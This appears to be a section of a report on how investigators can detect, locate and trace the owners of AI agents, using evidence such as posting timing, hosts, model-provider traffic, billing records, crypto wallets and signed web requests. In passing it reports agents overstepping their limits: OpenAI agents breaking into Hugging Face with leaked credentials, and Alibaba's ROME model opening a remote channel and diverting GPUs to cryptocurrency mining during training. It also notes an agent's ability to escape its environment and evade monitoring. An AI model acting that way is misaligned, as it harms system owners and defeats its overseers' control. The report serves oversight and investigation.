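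A bigger problem is that the experts were supposed to distinguish autonomous AI from AI under human direction, and over-thoroughness seems poorly suited to that. An agent also scrambles the entire codebase when a criminal tells it to disguise some code. The pattern is reasonable evidence that a language model did the work, but it shows little about whether a person was directing it.

Like the rest of the study, the experts' ranking is untested. One of them explained that security teams don't normally record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this makes no difference to stopping the attack. Until they do, nobody can calculate how often these patterns appear in attacks by people.

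### Whether anyone is steering

The largest attempt to distinguish autonomous agents from ones steered by people is *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), which used data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents there discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion and published manifestos against humanity, and many people took this as a sign that machines were developing a will of their own. Li examined how much of this behavior people had caused.

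Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that wakes an agent at set intervals. Moltbook's instructions set the interval at four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while prompts from a person would make the intervals less even. He measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give well over 1.

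Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous range, 54.8% in the human-influenced range and 29.9% in between. The remaining 82% of all accounts had posted too little to classify. None of the six viral themes he traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

Li did not know whether any given post had been prompted by a person, so he could not measure how often his method was wrong. His main check was a shutdown in early February, after which every agent needed new login credentials. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and concludes that people brought their agents back first. Elsewhere he attributes a rise in regular accounts to autonomous agents coming back before people did. These explanations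 conflict. The reset also affected every agent, so somebody presumably had to reconnect the regular ones too.

Irregular timing also has innocent causes. Lewis (2026) lists several in *Autoreflection*: another user mentions the agent and wakes it early, the site limits its requests, its owner's laptop shuts down, or it wakes on time and decides not to post. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers ran their own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes and restarted failed sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. This changed when the agents ran, but the researchers did not tell them what to post.

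Lewis concludes that "regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential". The second half seems right, but the first needs a qualification. Posting on the minute, day and night, for a week rules out a person typing each post at the time, but not a person who wrote the posts in advance and set a timer to publish them. Li concedes that an operator could schedule prompts in the same way.

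Very fast activity has the same limitation. Lewis describes an account called eudaemon_0 that published two comments of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart, so nobody typed them by hand. Moltbook once suspended this account for failing a test meant to prove that it was an AI. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), more than half of the first comments on Moltbook posts arrived within a minute, too fast for anyone to have read the post and written a reply.

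Four of the busiest accounts, which produced about a third of the comments Li had collected by 5 February, appear to have belonged to a flooding campaign, probably run by one person. Their comments often appeared on the same post within seconds of one another. The posting was automatic, but somebody was still behind it. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more cautious on this point than most Moltbook research. It limits its conclusions to text that looks agent-like, because nobody on the project had checked who or what produced it.

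### Why the finding covers only the period observed

Among the accounts Li was already following, the share that looked autonomous fell by 4.7 percentage points when he extended his observations from ten days to fourteen, because some that had seemed regular turned out not to be. Anyone observing an apparently unattended agent can be misled in the same way by watching too briefly. The owner of the price-watching agent checked on it about once a week, so someone who watched it from Monday to Thursday could easily have concluded that it had no owner.

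A period with no visible instructions can be weak evidence that nobody is steering an agent. For a rough calculation, suppose that a person sends instructions at random times, once a week on average, and that the observer would notice every one. The chance of seeing none on a given day is e<sup>−1/7</sup>, or about 87%, compared with 100% if nobody is steering. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.15, so one quiet day is hardly evidence. Two quiet weeks give a ratio of about 7, but this drops to about 1.2 if the observer would notice only one instruction in ten.

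Most observers would miss a large share of an agent's instructions, and even a model provider that keeps transcripts may struggle to tell which ones came from a person. In the *Behavioral Determinants* experiment, a timer sent each agent a short prompt at the start of every session, and such a prompt can look just like one a person wrote.

A person can also steer an agent without sending it a message. OpenClaw agents read their personality and standing instructions from text files each time they wake. An owner can give an agent a new purpose by changing a line in one of those files. The agent would keep posting on schedule, so the timing of its posts would not reveal the change.

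An investigator who finds no sign of a person should state which records they examined and the dates covered. For example, they might write that the host's login records and the provider's transcripts contain no recognisable human instruction between 3 and 17 March. That finding would not rule out an owner who gave the agent all the instructions it needed on 2 March.

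## Finding where the agent runs

An investigator who has concluded that an AI agent is at work usually has at least one internet address from a server's logs. Public registries list which company holds each block of addresses, so anyone can find out within minutes which company an address belongs to, such as a cloud company or home internet provider. Only that company can tell which customer was using the address at the time.

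But the address may lead to the wrong machine. It identifies the computer that made the last connection, and an agent can send its traffic through other people's computers. Hugging Face traced its intruder to a batch of sandboxes and a hijacked program at Modal, but the models that chose the actions were running on OpenAI's machines.

### Software, model and memory

An agent can also be in several places at once, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Bollinger and colleagues describe agents as a stack of separate layers. The model does the reasoning and needs by far the most hardware. The harness carries out the model's commands and can run on an ordinary laptop. The third layer, memory, is needed because a model retains nothing from one request to the next. The harness typically keeps the history in the machine's working memory or a fast database during a session, and in a long-term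 database afterwards.

Three different companies can run these parts. The price-watching agent's harness runs on the small server its owner rents, and its model runs at the model provider. If she keeps the record of past deals in an online database, a third company holds the agent's memory. Shutting down the server would stop the purchases, but anyone with her passwords could connect a new harness to the same model and database, and the agent would resume roughly where it stopped.

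For most purposes the machine to find is the one that runs the harness, because the agent's commands go out from there.

### What each observer sees in four common arrangements

The study by Bollinger and colleagues sorts agents into four arrangements, which can overlap.

In the first, a company runs an agent for its own use, on its own servers or in a rented cloud, and calls a commercial model. The host sees a business customer with busy machines. The model provider receives every reasoning step but may keep no log of it. A network operator may see nothing, because the large clouds also sell access to leading models. A request from a server to a model in the same cloud doesn't have to cross the public internet. The company has the best records, since its monitoring tools can store each input, output and tool call. A member of the public sees none of this unless somebody makes a mistake,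 such as leaving a monitoring dashboard open to the internet.

The second arrangement is an agent inside a vendor's product, such as an assistant in accounting software that hundreds of businesses use. The vendor often installs the agent in the client's cloud account, so the host's records lead to the client. But the client didn't build the agent and gets only a filtered report of what it does. The vendor holds fuller records, and only the vendor could notice the same odd behaviour across many clients. The model provider probably receives all the requests under the vendor's account and may not be able to tell the clients apart. A network operator sees encrypted traffic between the client's cloud, the vendor and the provider. The public can look up the vendor's security rating and sometimes a published list of its software components. These help a business decide whether to buy the product,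 but they don't show where a particular agent runs.

The third arrangement combines local software with a remote model. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, runs on the user's computer, where it can read and change files, and sends requests to a model at Anthropic. The user is the host, so no cloud company has anything to inspect. The internet provider can see the computer look up Anthropic's address and exchange encrypted data with it. The model provider receives the requests and the address they come from, so it is the outsider best placed to find the machine. It may still lack part of the record. When an Anthropic model operates a whole desktop, for instance, the user's systems store the screenshots, keystrokes and files. A member of the public sees only what the agent does on other people's sites.

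In the fourth arrangement, everything runs locally, including an open-weight model, so there is no model provider or outside host. The network operator sees visits to websites that use the same protocols as a browser. The public might see code that the agent contributes to an open project, or a complaint from someone it has dealt with.

### Watching traffic to the big model providers

The study's preferred detection method is to watch for connections to the big model providers. The interviewee who suggested it estimated that a leading model needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models. Some designs need 72 or more. Few companies can run models on that scale for the public, so an agent that depends on a leading model has to keep contacting one of them.

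That reasoning is sound, but it only makes the contact a sign of AI use, not of lost control. A closely supervised coding assistant contacts its provider at every step, and so does an agent whose owner has died. If both are certain to make this contact, the likelihood ratio is 1, and observing it doesn't change the probability that the agent is rogue.

Unusually heavy traffic would be stronger evidence, but a single agent is unlikely to produce it. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent might generate 5 million tokens (word fragments) of output a day, costing about $75. A small team of programmers could easily use as much. Another interviewee, an AI security engineer who had spent years trying to flag abnormal server behaviour automatically, said, "We never really succeeded at that."

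The method works much better on a machine that has no reason to use AI. If a hospital's database server starts contacting a model provider every few seconds, something is probably wrong. The hospital's technicians would know that the server shouldn't be doing this, but a network operator that carries traffic for thousands of customers usually wouldn't.

The study's summary also suggests that outsiders can do this monitoring without privileged access. This seems wrong, because a member of the public can't watch a stranger's connections. The study recommends using public collections of address lookups, but these generally record that some computer looked up an address without identifying the computer.

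Resellers weaken the method further. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a market where resellers sell cheap access to American models, using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk. An agent that buys from such a reseller may connect only to the reseller's address. The model provider then sees the reseller's request and an account that belongs to somebody else.

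The method also would not have helped Hugging Face in July. The agents belonged to OpenAI, a model provider, so their requests for reasoning presumably never left its own systems.

### How far an agent can get without a model provider

An agent built on an open-weight model avoids the bottleneck, but the model is somewhat weaker. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

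The gap seems to be wider for hacking. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two somewhat older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

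According to Epoch AI, the best open model in October was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been in March or April. It is probably less capable than the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, but it is good enough to do damage. Epoch AI also reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

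Few people can run the best open-weight models at home. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even compressed to four bits each, they would fill about 1.5 terabytes, the combined memory of nearly fifty high-end gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most people who wanted to run this model would have to rent the hardware, so a host would again be involved, and it would know that it had rented out a large cluster of GPUs. Such an order is unusual for a private individual but common for an AI company.

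Smaller models fit on a home computer. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed a software engineer who called models that run on machines costing under $5,000 "really not that smart" and expected rising hardware prices to push more people towards the big providers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. Both can be right, and if the gap hasn't grown, a good gaming computer can now run something about as capable as the leading models of late 2025. The owner of the price-watching agent could probably move it to a computer in her spare room without losing much capability, and neither a host nor a model provider would know it existed.

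### Scans that count exposed model servers

Some local models are visible from outside because their owners have left them open to the internet. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on and requires no password. A common installation method opens it to other machines, and without a firewall anyone can then use it. Researchers find these servers by contacting every IPv4 address (the older and still dominant kind of internet address) and checking whether Ollama replies.

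Xu, Li and colleagues did this almost every day for a year for *Ollama in the Wild* (2026). They found 152,137 addresses in total, but only 16,059 on the last day, 13 February 2026. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on a single day, and half lasted five days or less. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found a similar total of 175,108 over 293 days. An investigator can visit only the servers that are up now, which are far fewer than the totals that headlines tend to use.

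The newest count, 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, is lower. It comes from the security company Rapid7 and is reported in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). Owners may have closed many servers since February, or the two scans may have counted differently. Scans also miss servers on ports (the numbered channels on which programs listen) that they don't check. Xu and colleagues checked only Ollama's usual port, and Censys' *Ollama Drama* found more than a quarter of servers on other ports.

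The scans give different results for where the servers are. SentinelLABS classified 56% of them as belonging to fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, but only 32% when it used broader categories. It could not classify 16% to 19%. Xu and colleagues looked at the names that network operators give to their addresses and could link only about 10% to home or telecom connections, but 57% of the addresses had no name. Nobody knows how many of these servers are in people's homes. For a server in a home, the public record lists the internet company, not the household.

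A model server is not an agent. The model Xu and colleagues saw most often is 271 megabytes, far too small to handle a long task. Nearly half of the servers SentinelLABS studied advertised that their models could use tools, but this means only that somebody could build an agent on them.

Scans for agent software come closer to finding where an agent runs. *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys scanned for control panels of OpenClaw, the program behind many of the agents on Moltbook, and found two on the open internet in mid-January 2026 and 85,478 by 7 April. So a member of the public can locate many agents that run on their owners' machines, which is more than Bollinger and colleagues' account of local agents suggests. But these agents have careless owners, and someone who wanted to hide an agent would only have to leave the program's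 protective settings unchanged.

Exposed servers create another problem for an investigator, because strangers use them. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers in its study. Lenhard's company, which sells fraud detection, put 14 decoy model servers online in late October and received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Only about 6% of those addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything, so most visitors were apparently looking for servers to use. But an agent could do its reasoning on someone else's server without the owner's knowledge, and an investigator who traced it there would have found another victim.

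### What a host can learn about a customer's workload

A host that has found the right machine can see how heavily it is being used and which addresses it contacts, but can't tell from either what the work is for. GPUs at full load may be training a model, serving one to customers or mining cryptocurrency. The interviewee who favoured watching the model providers thought that the most visible sign of an agent running its own model would be a sudden jump in GPU use, or new hardware that nobody had authorised. The host can see the jump but not whether anybody authorised it, since customers don't normally explain why they want more machines.

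Alibaba had to deal with this problem while training an AI model called ROME, according to the developers' own paper, *Let It Flow* (2025). The developers were using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

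The developers knew from the first alert which servers were responsible, but they didn't know the cause. They treated it as an ordinary security incident and suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder. That was a sensible guess, since criminals often hijack cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals across several training runs.

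The developers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their system and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model used tools and ran code. In the model's logs, they found it starting the actions that had caused the alerts. It had opened a remote-access channel to an outside address and diverted GPUs from training to mining, though its tasks called for neither.

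The match in timing is good evidence. An intruder would have had little reason to act only while the model was running code, and the logs make an intruder even less likely. But the developers don't say how many episodes there were or include any of the logs, so outsiders can't verify the match.

An outside host would have had only the firewall alerts. An intruder who used the same servers in the same way could have set off identical ones. The firewall flagged the mining only because a security policy covered those servers. If a customer had rented them to mine, the same traffic would have been normal.

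### What a location is good for

ROME was running where its developers had put it when it did things that nobody had authorised. Conversely, a criminal can send an agent to work from a stranger's hijacked computer, and the agent may be doing exactly what its owner ordered. Finding an agent on a machine where it has no right to be is strong evidence that somebody or something has broken in, but the investigator still has to find out whether a person ordered the break-in.

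Location matters more for deciding what to do next. It identifies a company or household that can disconnect the machine, and it shows whose records to ask for. An investigator should ask for a copy of the machine's disk and working memory before anyone switches the machine off, because the notes from the agent's current session may exist only in working memory. The copy may include the harness, its standing instructions and the passwords it uses for its model and its database, which would lead to the agent's other locations.

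The host of the price-watching agent could do all this in an afternoon. It knows which of its machines the agent runs on, and a copy of that machine's disk would probably contain the owner's original instructions. To reach the owner, it could start with the name on the account and the card used to pay for the server.

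## Following the payment trail

The host of the price-watching agent has a customer's name on file and charges a card every month. Many other agents leave a similar trail, because servers and inference cost money. To follow it, an investigator has to trace a charge, such as a month's server rental, to a person or company whose identity somebody has checked.

| Record | Who holds it | Identity check behind it | Whether an outsider can read it |
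|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoice | The host | Usually an e-mail address and a working card | Only with the host's consent or a legal demand |
| Card or bank account | The bank | Government ID when the customer opened the account | Only with a legal demand |
| Prepaid model credits | The model provider | Usually an e-mail address and a working card, sometimes photo ID | Only with the provider's consent or a legal demand |
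| Reseller's account | The reseller | Whatever the reseller asks for, possibly nothing | Only if the reseller keeps records and cooperates |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Nobody has a customer file for the wallet itself, but an exchange may have one for whoever bought the coins | None for the wallet, usually government ID at a large exchange | Anyone can read the payments, but the exchange's file takes a legal demand |

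The bank's file is usually the most reliable, because most countries' money-laundering laws require banks to verify their customers' identities. The host knows only which card was charged. American police can get the name behind a card with a subpoena, a legal demand for records that is easier to obtain than a search warrant. To get the same name, a victim normally has to go to the police, or sue an unknown defendant and ask the court for a subpoena.

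The trail can also stop early. A prepaid card bought with cash leads only to a shop, and an invoice for inference may lead only to a reseller. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's computer has no billing relationship with anyone, as Bollinger and colleagues point out. The only payment left to trace is the owner's electricity bill, and a gaming computer that draws half a kilowatt around the clock adds only a couple of dollars a day to it.

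### Identity checks at cloud companies and model providers

A host would know more about its customers if the law required it to verify their identities. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies do this for foreign customers, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) explains. The companies' foreign resellers would have had to do the same, according to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. The proposal was still not law in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies that is based on a copy from that month.

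The department did bring a rule with a narrower purpose into force on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop companies in Macau and certain countries from renting advanced American chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these countries are the ones under a US arms embargo, including China. Overseas data centres that supply such companies with large amounts of computing power now need a licence and must look into who owns their customers.

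Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, gives the threshold as 12 million points of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800 on the scale that American export rules use, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A single agent needs far less than that, so the rule will rarely help anyone identify one. Faisal also relays a report that Nvidia now asks smaller cloud companies for customer lists before it allocates chips. Those lists wouldn't help with the price-watching agent, because its small server has no GPU.

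India went further in 2022, when its national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered cloud companies and virtual server providers to keep customers' validated names and addresses for at least five years. An Indian host may therefore have a customer's name on file that an American host never asked for.

Model providers set their own rules for checking identity. Anthropic asks for ID in "a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The customer has to show a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a policy change in July concerned a small group of flagged accounts, whose holders could use the check to appeal. Most accounts have probably not been checked. An ID check is better evidence of a living owner than a paid bill, because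 the price-watching agent could keep using its dead owner's card but would struggle to show her physical passport to a camera.

### What an agent costs to run

A host could easily overlook an agent even if it reads its billing files closely, because the sums are small. Bollinger and colleagues estimate about $75 a day for 5 million tokens of output, at an implied $15 per million. Their estimate leaves out the charge for input, which includes the relevant history that a model has to read again at each step.

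Suppose the agent writes 500 tokens at each step and reads 20,000. To write 5 million tokens a day, it takes 10,000 steps and reads 200 million tokens. At $3 per million, reading costs $600 a day, eight times the $75 cost of the output. But providers often give a large discount on text they have kept from an earlier request, and at 90% off the reading costs only $60. With $10 for a server, the total is $145 a day, or about $53,000 a year.

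Using a cheaper model greatly reduces an agent's daily cost. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported cost of about a dollar an hour for the model MiniMax M2.5. With the same server, an agent using it would cost $34 a day.

A company that spends $1 million a year on cloud services would see its bill rise by about 5% with the expensive agent and by just over 1% with the cheap one. A new software project could easily raise the bill as much. On a private card, the expensive agent would cost about $4,400 a month, which most people would notice or be unable to pay. If forgotten, it could therefore keep running much longer on a company's account than on a private one.

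The price-watching agent is an exception because it does so little. If it takes 100 steps a day at the same prices, its inference costs about $1.35 a day. Nobody at the host or the bank would look into an amount that small.

### The $6,531 bill

In May 2026 an agent ran up a bill that its owner could hardly miss. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the incident from the point of view of the people the agent approached. DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May an account called JertLinc3522 asked DN42's volunteers to register it. It said it was a friendly AI agent whose user, JertLinc, wanted an index of the network, and that the key JertLinc had supplied for Amazon's cloud, AWS, would expire the following week.

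So the volunteers had an alias for the owner, a purpose and the host's name before they had any bill to follow. They could not be sure any of it was true. One of them suspected a scam, partly because the message didn't sound much like an agent.

Later that day the agent proposed to scan an enormous block of addresses every hour, and it started five large AWS servers for the job, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026). Cross (2026) explains in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that most of the cost came from a simpler mistake: the deployment kept failing, and the agent created duplicate servers each time it tried again.

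The owner shut the agent down within about a day. The bill came to $6,531.30, about what the $145-a-day agent would cost in 45 days. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

This owner came forward because of the bill, so nobody had to trace them. They wrote from an address at Proton Mail, a privacy-minded e-mail provider, and asked for donations in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. A message under the account name that the agent had been using also argued that the writer should get a refund because the agent had made the mistake. AWS presumably had a payment method on file, but the public had only an alias, the e-mail address and the donation request, none of which identifies anybody.

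Somebody stopped the agent and got AWS to lower the bill, which is evidence that the agent had an owner. The size of the bill was not, since an abandoned agent with the same fault could have run up the same charges on its first day.

Outsiders can still pick the wrong person. In August, Cross's article wrongly named the operator as "lantian", the blogger who had written about the agent. An investigator who relied on Cross's article would have pursued a witness instead of the operator.

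### Bills that lead to the wrong person

Stolen credentials cause the same problem in the billing records themselves. Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 AWS bill in one day. Attackers had obtained the agency's access keys, which let programs use its account, and had used them to run Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service.

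That invoice could be entirely accurate and still lead to the victim. Anyone who took the user accounts in the July intrusion at face value would likewise have been led to a victim, because OpenAI's agents were using leaked credentials.

The host can often tell theft from ordinary use by looking at how the account was used before. Its logs normally record which key made a request and the address it came from. If a small agency's staff have only ever used a key from their office to store photographs, and someone in another country suddenly starts using it to order large amounts of inference, the key has probably been stolen. The account holder's word is weaker evidence, because a person who regrets a bill has a reason to blame a thief.

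Most victims would notice $14,000 of spending in one day, though perhaps not in time to stop it. Wiggers reports practitioners' warnings that cloud billing lags agents' spending by about a day. An agent that used stolen keys to spend $145 a day would take more than three months to reach the same total, and a large company might never question the charges.

### Wallets and payment systems built for agents

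Some agents pay without a card or an account. The most widely used system for this is x402, which Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* An agent requests something that a website sells, such as data, and the site replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation to pay, usually in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. An intermediary then submits the payment to a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read, and pays the transaction fee.

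An investigator can look up the amount, the time and both wallet addresses without asking anyone's permission. Identifying the payer takes some care, because the intermediary appears as the sender of the transaction and the real payer is in another field.

It is harder to tell who made a payment, because anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend from it and, as Ling and colleagues put it, "nothing on-chain marks who controls a payment". The payment may also not have been for anything an agent bought. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the ledger as any other USDC transfer that uses this form of authorisation.

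Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, one of the blockchains x402 uses, between September 2025 and June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, averaging about 32 cents each. To find out how many were real purchases, the researchers grouped wallets that appeared to be linked, for example because the same source had funded them, and checked whether the money left the group.

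About 21% of the payments were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a linked group. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name, although the true figure for independent purchases may be much higher.

Linked wallets can have different owners. Some companies manage wallets for many customers' agents and top them all up from one fund. On the ledger, this looks the same as one person paying from many wallets. The company's customer records would distinguish the two cases, but they are private.

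An investigator can also trace the tokens back to an exchange where somebody bought them with ordinary money. If the exchange checked the buyer's ID, a court order may reveal their name. But the buyer may have passed the tokens on long before the agent spent them.

An agent can also buy inference without an account. defiprime's *The AI Agent Economy Onchain* describes ClawRouter, which forwards requests to AI models and charges a few cents in USDC for each. If the police demanded its customer records, it might have only a wallet address to give them.

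The card networks took a different approach in 2025, when Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes that give an agent a token, a substitute number linked to a customer's real card. The agent can then pay by itself, and the bank still knows whose card it is. A criminal would have little reason to choose this over a wallet, so these schemes will mostly help with agents whose owners aren't hiding.

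### Agents that are supposed to pay for themselves

Qu and colleagues define a self-funding agent as one whose expected revenue covers what it spends on inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts over the same period. To check this, an investigator needs to know both the income and the costs, and a public wallet may show only some of each.

A wallet can be misleading, as one owner's experiment shows. In August 2026 somebody in Poland gave an agent a server, a wallet with 21.50 USDC and instructions to pay for itself. A month later the wallet held 22.61 USDC, according to *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, the owner's request for funding to continue the project. Anyone who looked up the wallet would have seen a small profit.

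The owner was paying for the server, at an estimated $10 a day. The agent had earned $1.11 against costs of about $300. The owner calls this roughly 125 times too little, but these figures put it closer to 270 times. Poor work does not seem to explain the shortfall, since the agent had entered 50 competitions for paid tasks, with no rejections and two first places. All its earnings came from these competitions, and it never sold anything.

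Other agents are advertised as self-funding from the start. A company called Conway publishes a template for them, the Automaton, which regularly checks its own wallet. According to Bankless, the agent saves money when its balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. OKX points out that the accounting and transaction checks run on Conway's own closed-source server. The agent therefore still depends on Conway, and an investigator could ask the company about it.

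*Surviving as an AI Agent* lists Fortune Cat, an agent on Conway's servers, as its author. The article reports a balance of about $7.61 in credits after more than 230 hours, but that figure doesn't show whether the agent earned the credits or its creator provided them.

Another agent's wallet may be out of its creator's reach. Autonomys' *An AI agent that manages its own compute and remembers itself* says that sealed hardware generates and keeps the wallet's key, so no human ever sees it. When the agent runs short of computing credits, it buys more with USDC that users have sent. Even if the vendor's description is right, the creator could still send the agent money, and the ledger would list that money like anyone else's.

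Qu and colleagues conclude that there is still little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. One agent they cite made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That is about $29 a day, not quite enough to run the $34-a-day agent above.

An agent that breaks even could still be under somebody's control. Its owner might check on it every day and take the profits. Qu and colleagues expect the first self-funding agents to share a wallet or their surplus with their developers, because that gives developers a reason to build them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that an agent's wallet does not stop a system administrator from shutting down its server.

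Conversely, an agent can escape its owner's control without earning any money. OpenAI paid for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Bollinger and colleagues warn that an agent outside its original environment might take computing power instead of buying it. Covering its own costs is therefore a poor criterion for a rogue agent, and it is also hard to check. The price-watching agent may have met this criterion for months while its owner was alive, if its profits went into the bank account her card drew on.

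## Finding the owner and establishing what was authorised

A bill or a bank's file may give an investigator the name of whoever set an agent running. That owner may have died since, like the owner of the price-watching agent, or may not know what the agent is doing, as OpenAI didn't in July. The owner may also know about the conduct but never have wanted it. An investigator therefore has to find out separately whether an owner exists, whether the owner knows about the conduct and whether the owner intended it. The evidence usually gets harder to obtain in that order.

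### What an agent declares about itself

The easiest lead to check is how the agent identifies itself. Many agents name their software in a header sent with each web request, and some have a profile page or an email address. But a program can put any name in the header, including Google's.

Researchers have proposed identifiers that would give an observer more information. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching one to important outputs, such as purchases, to link them to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, because two sessions with the same model may belong to different people.

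The most useful proposal for finding an owner is identity binding, which Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Somebody checks the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent or its actions, as a vehicle registry links a number plate to a driver. The name can stay private. A trusted intermediary could release it only for legal action, or could confirm that a real person is responsible for the agent without naming them.

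That confirmation would show only that an owner existed on the day of the check. The owner of the price-watching agent could have passed the check and died a month later. An identifier that expired weekly unless she renewed it in person would be better evidence, but few people would do that to run a shopping program.

Some identifiers need no central registry. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an agent's attributes include a fingerprint of its model's files and a cryptographically generated identifier for its owner. Anyone can generate such an owner identifier in seconds, so it identifies a person only if someone has checked whose it is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet, from local ones, which work only within the service that issued them. An investigator who finds a local identifier in a log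 still has to work out which service issued it.

### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is a scheme that lets websites check which operator an automated visitor comes from. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is still developing it as a standard. A working group adopted the current draft on 1 September 2026, according to the document history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

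The agent's operator creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other in a directory at a fixed address on a website. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key. In the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a header called Signature-Agent gives the receiving site the directory's location. The site downloads the published key and checks the signature. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, so a program can't pass for Google's crawler just by using its name.

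A valid signature shows that the sender had the secret key and that whoever controls the website published the matching public key. An investigator can then contact the company named on the site or the registrar that sold the domain name. If a vendor signs for all its customers' agents, the signature identifies only the vendor, and the vendor has to look up the customer.

None of this shows who is directing the agent now. Suppose the price-watching agent signs its requests with a key that its owner published on her website. The software would keep signing after her death, and every signature would be valid until the website went offline. A thief who copied the key could also sign as her. An agent that works through somebody else's hijacked program, as OpenAI's agents did at Modal, might leave no signature, or might leave the hijacked customer's signature.

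Related drafts add detail but little certainty about the owner. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which a signer states its identity, its purpose and how often it expects to send requests, but the signer can lie. Pauly's (2026) proposal to another IETF working group supports several kinds of key, including pseudonymous ones, which can show that the same signer has come back. This helps to connect two incidents but doesn't reveal who the signer is.

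Signatures will mostly identify owners who are willing to be found. Until nearly all legitimate agents sign their requests, a missing signature is hardly suspicious.

### Notice, deadlines and silence

When an agent's declared identity doesn't reveal its owner, an investigator can still try to reach the owner through the host. Public registries of internet addresses usually list an e-mail address for abuse complaints. The host can match the complaint to a customer and forward it.

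The host should copy the machine's contents before anyone writes to the owner, because a notice would warn an owner who has something to hide. American police can require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order, but a private investigator can only ask the provider to keep them.

The notice should describe the conduct and give a deadline for replying, along with the consequences of missing it. Domain registrars already have a similar rule. The standard contract of ICANN, which coordinates domain names, lets a registrar suspend a domain if its holder doesn't answer a query about their contact details within 15 days.

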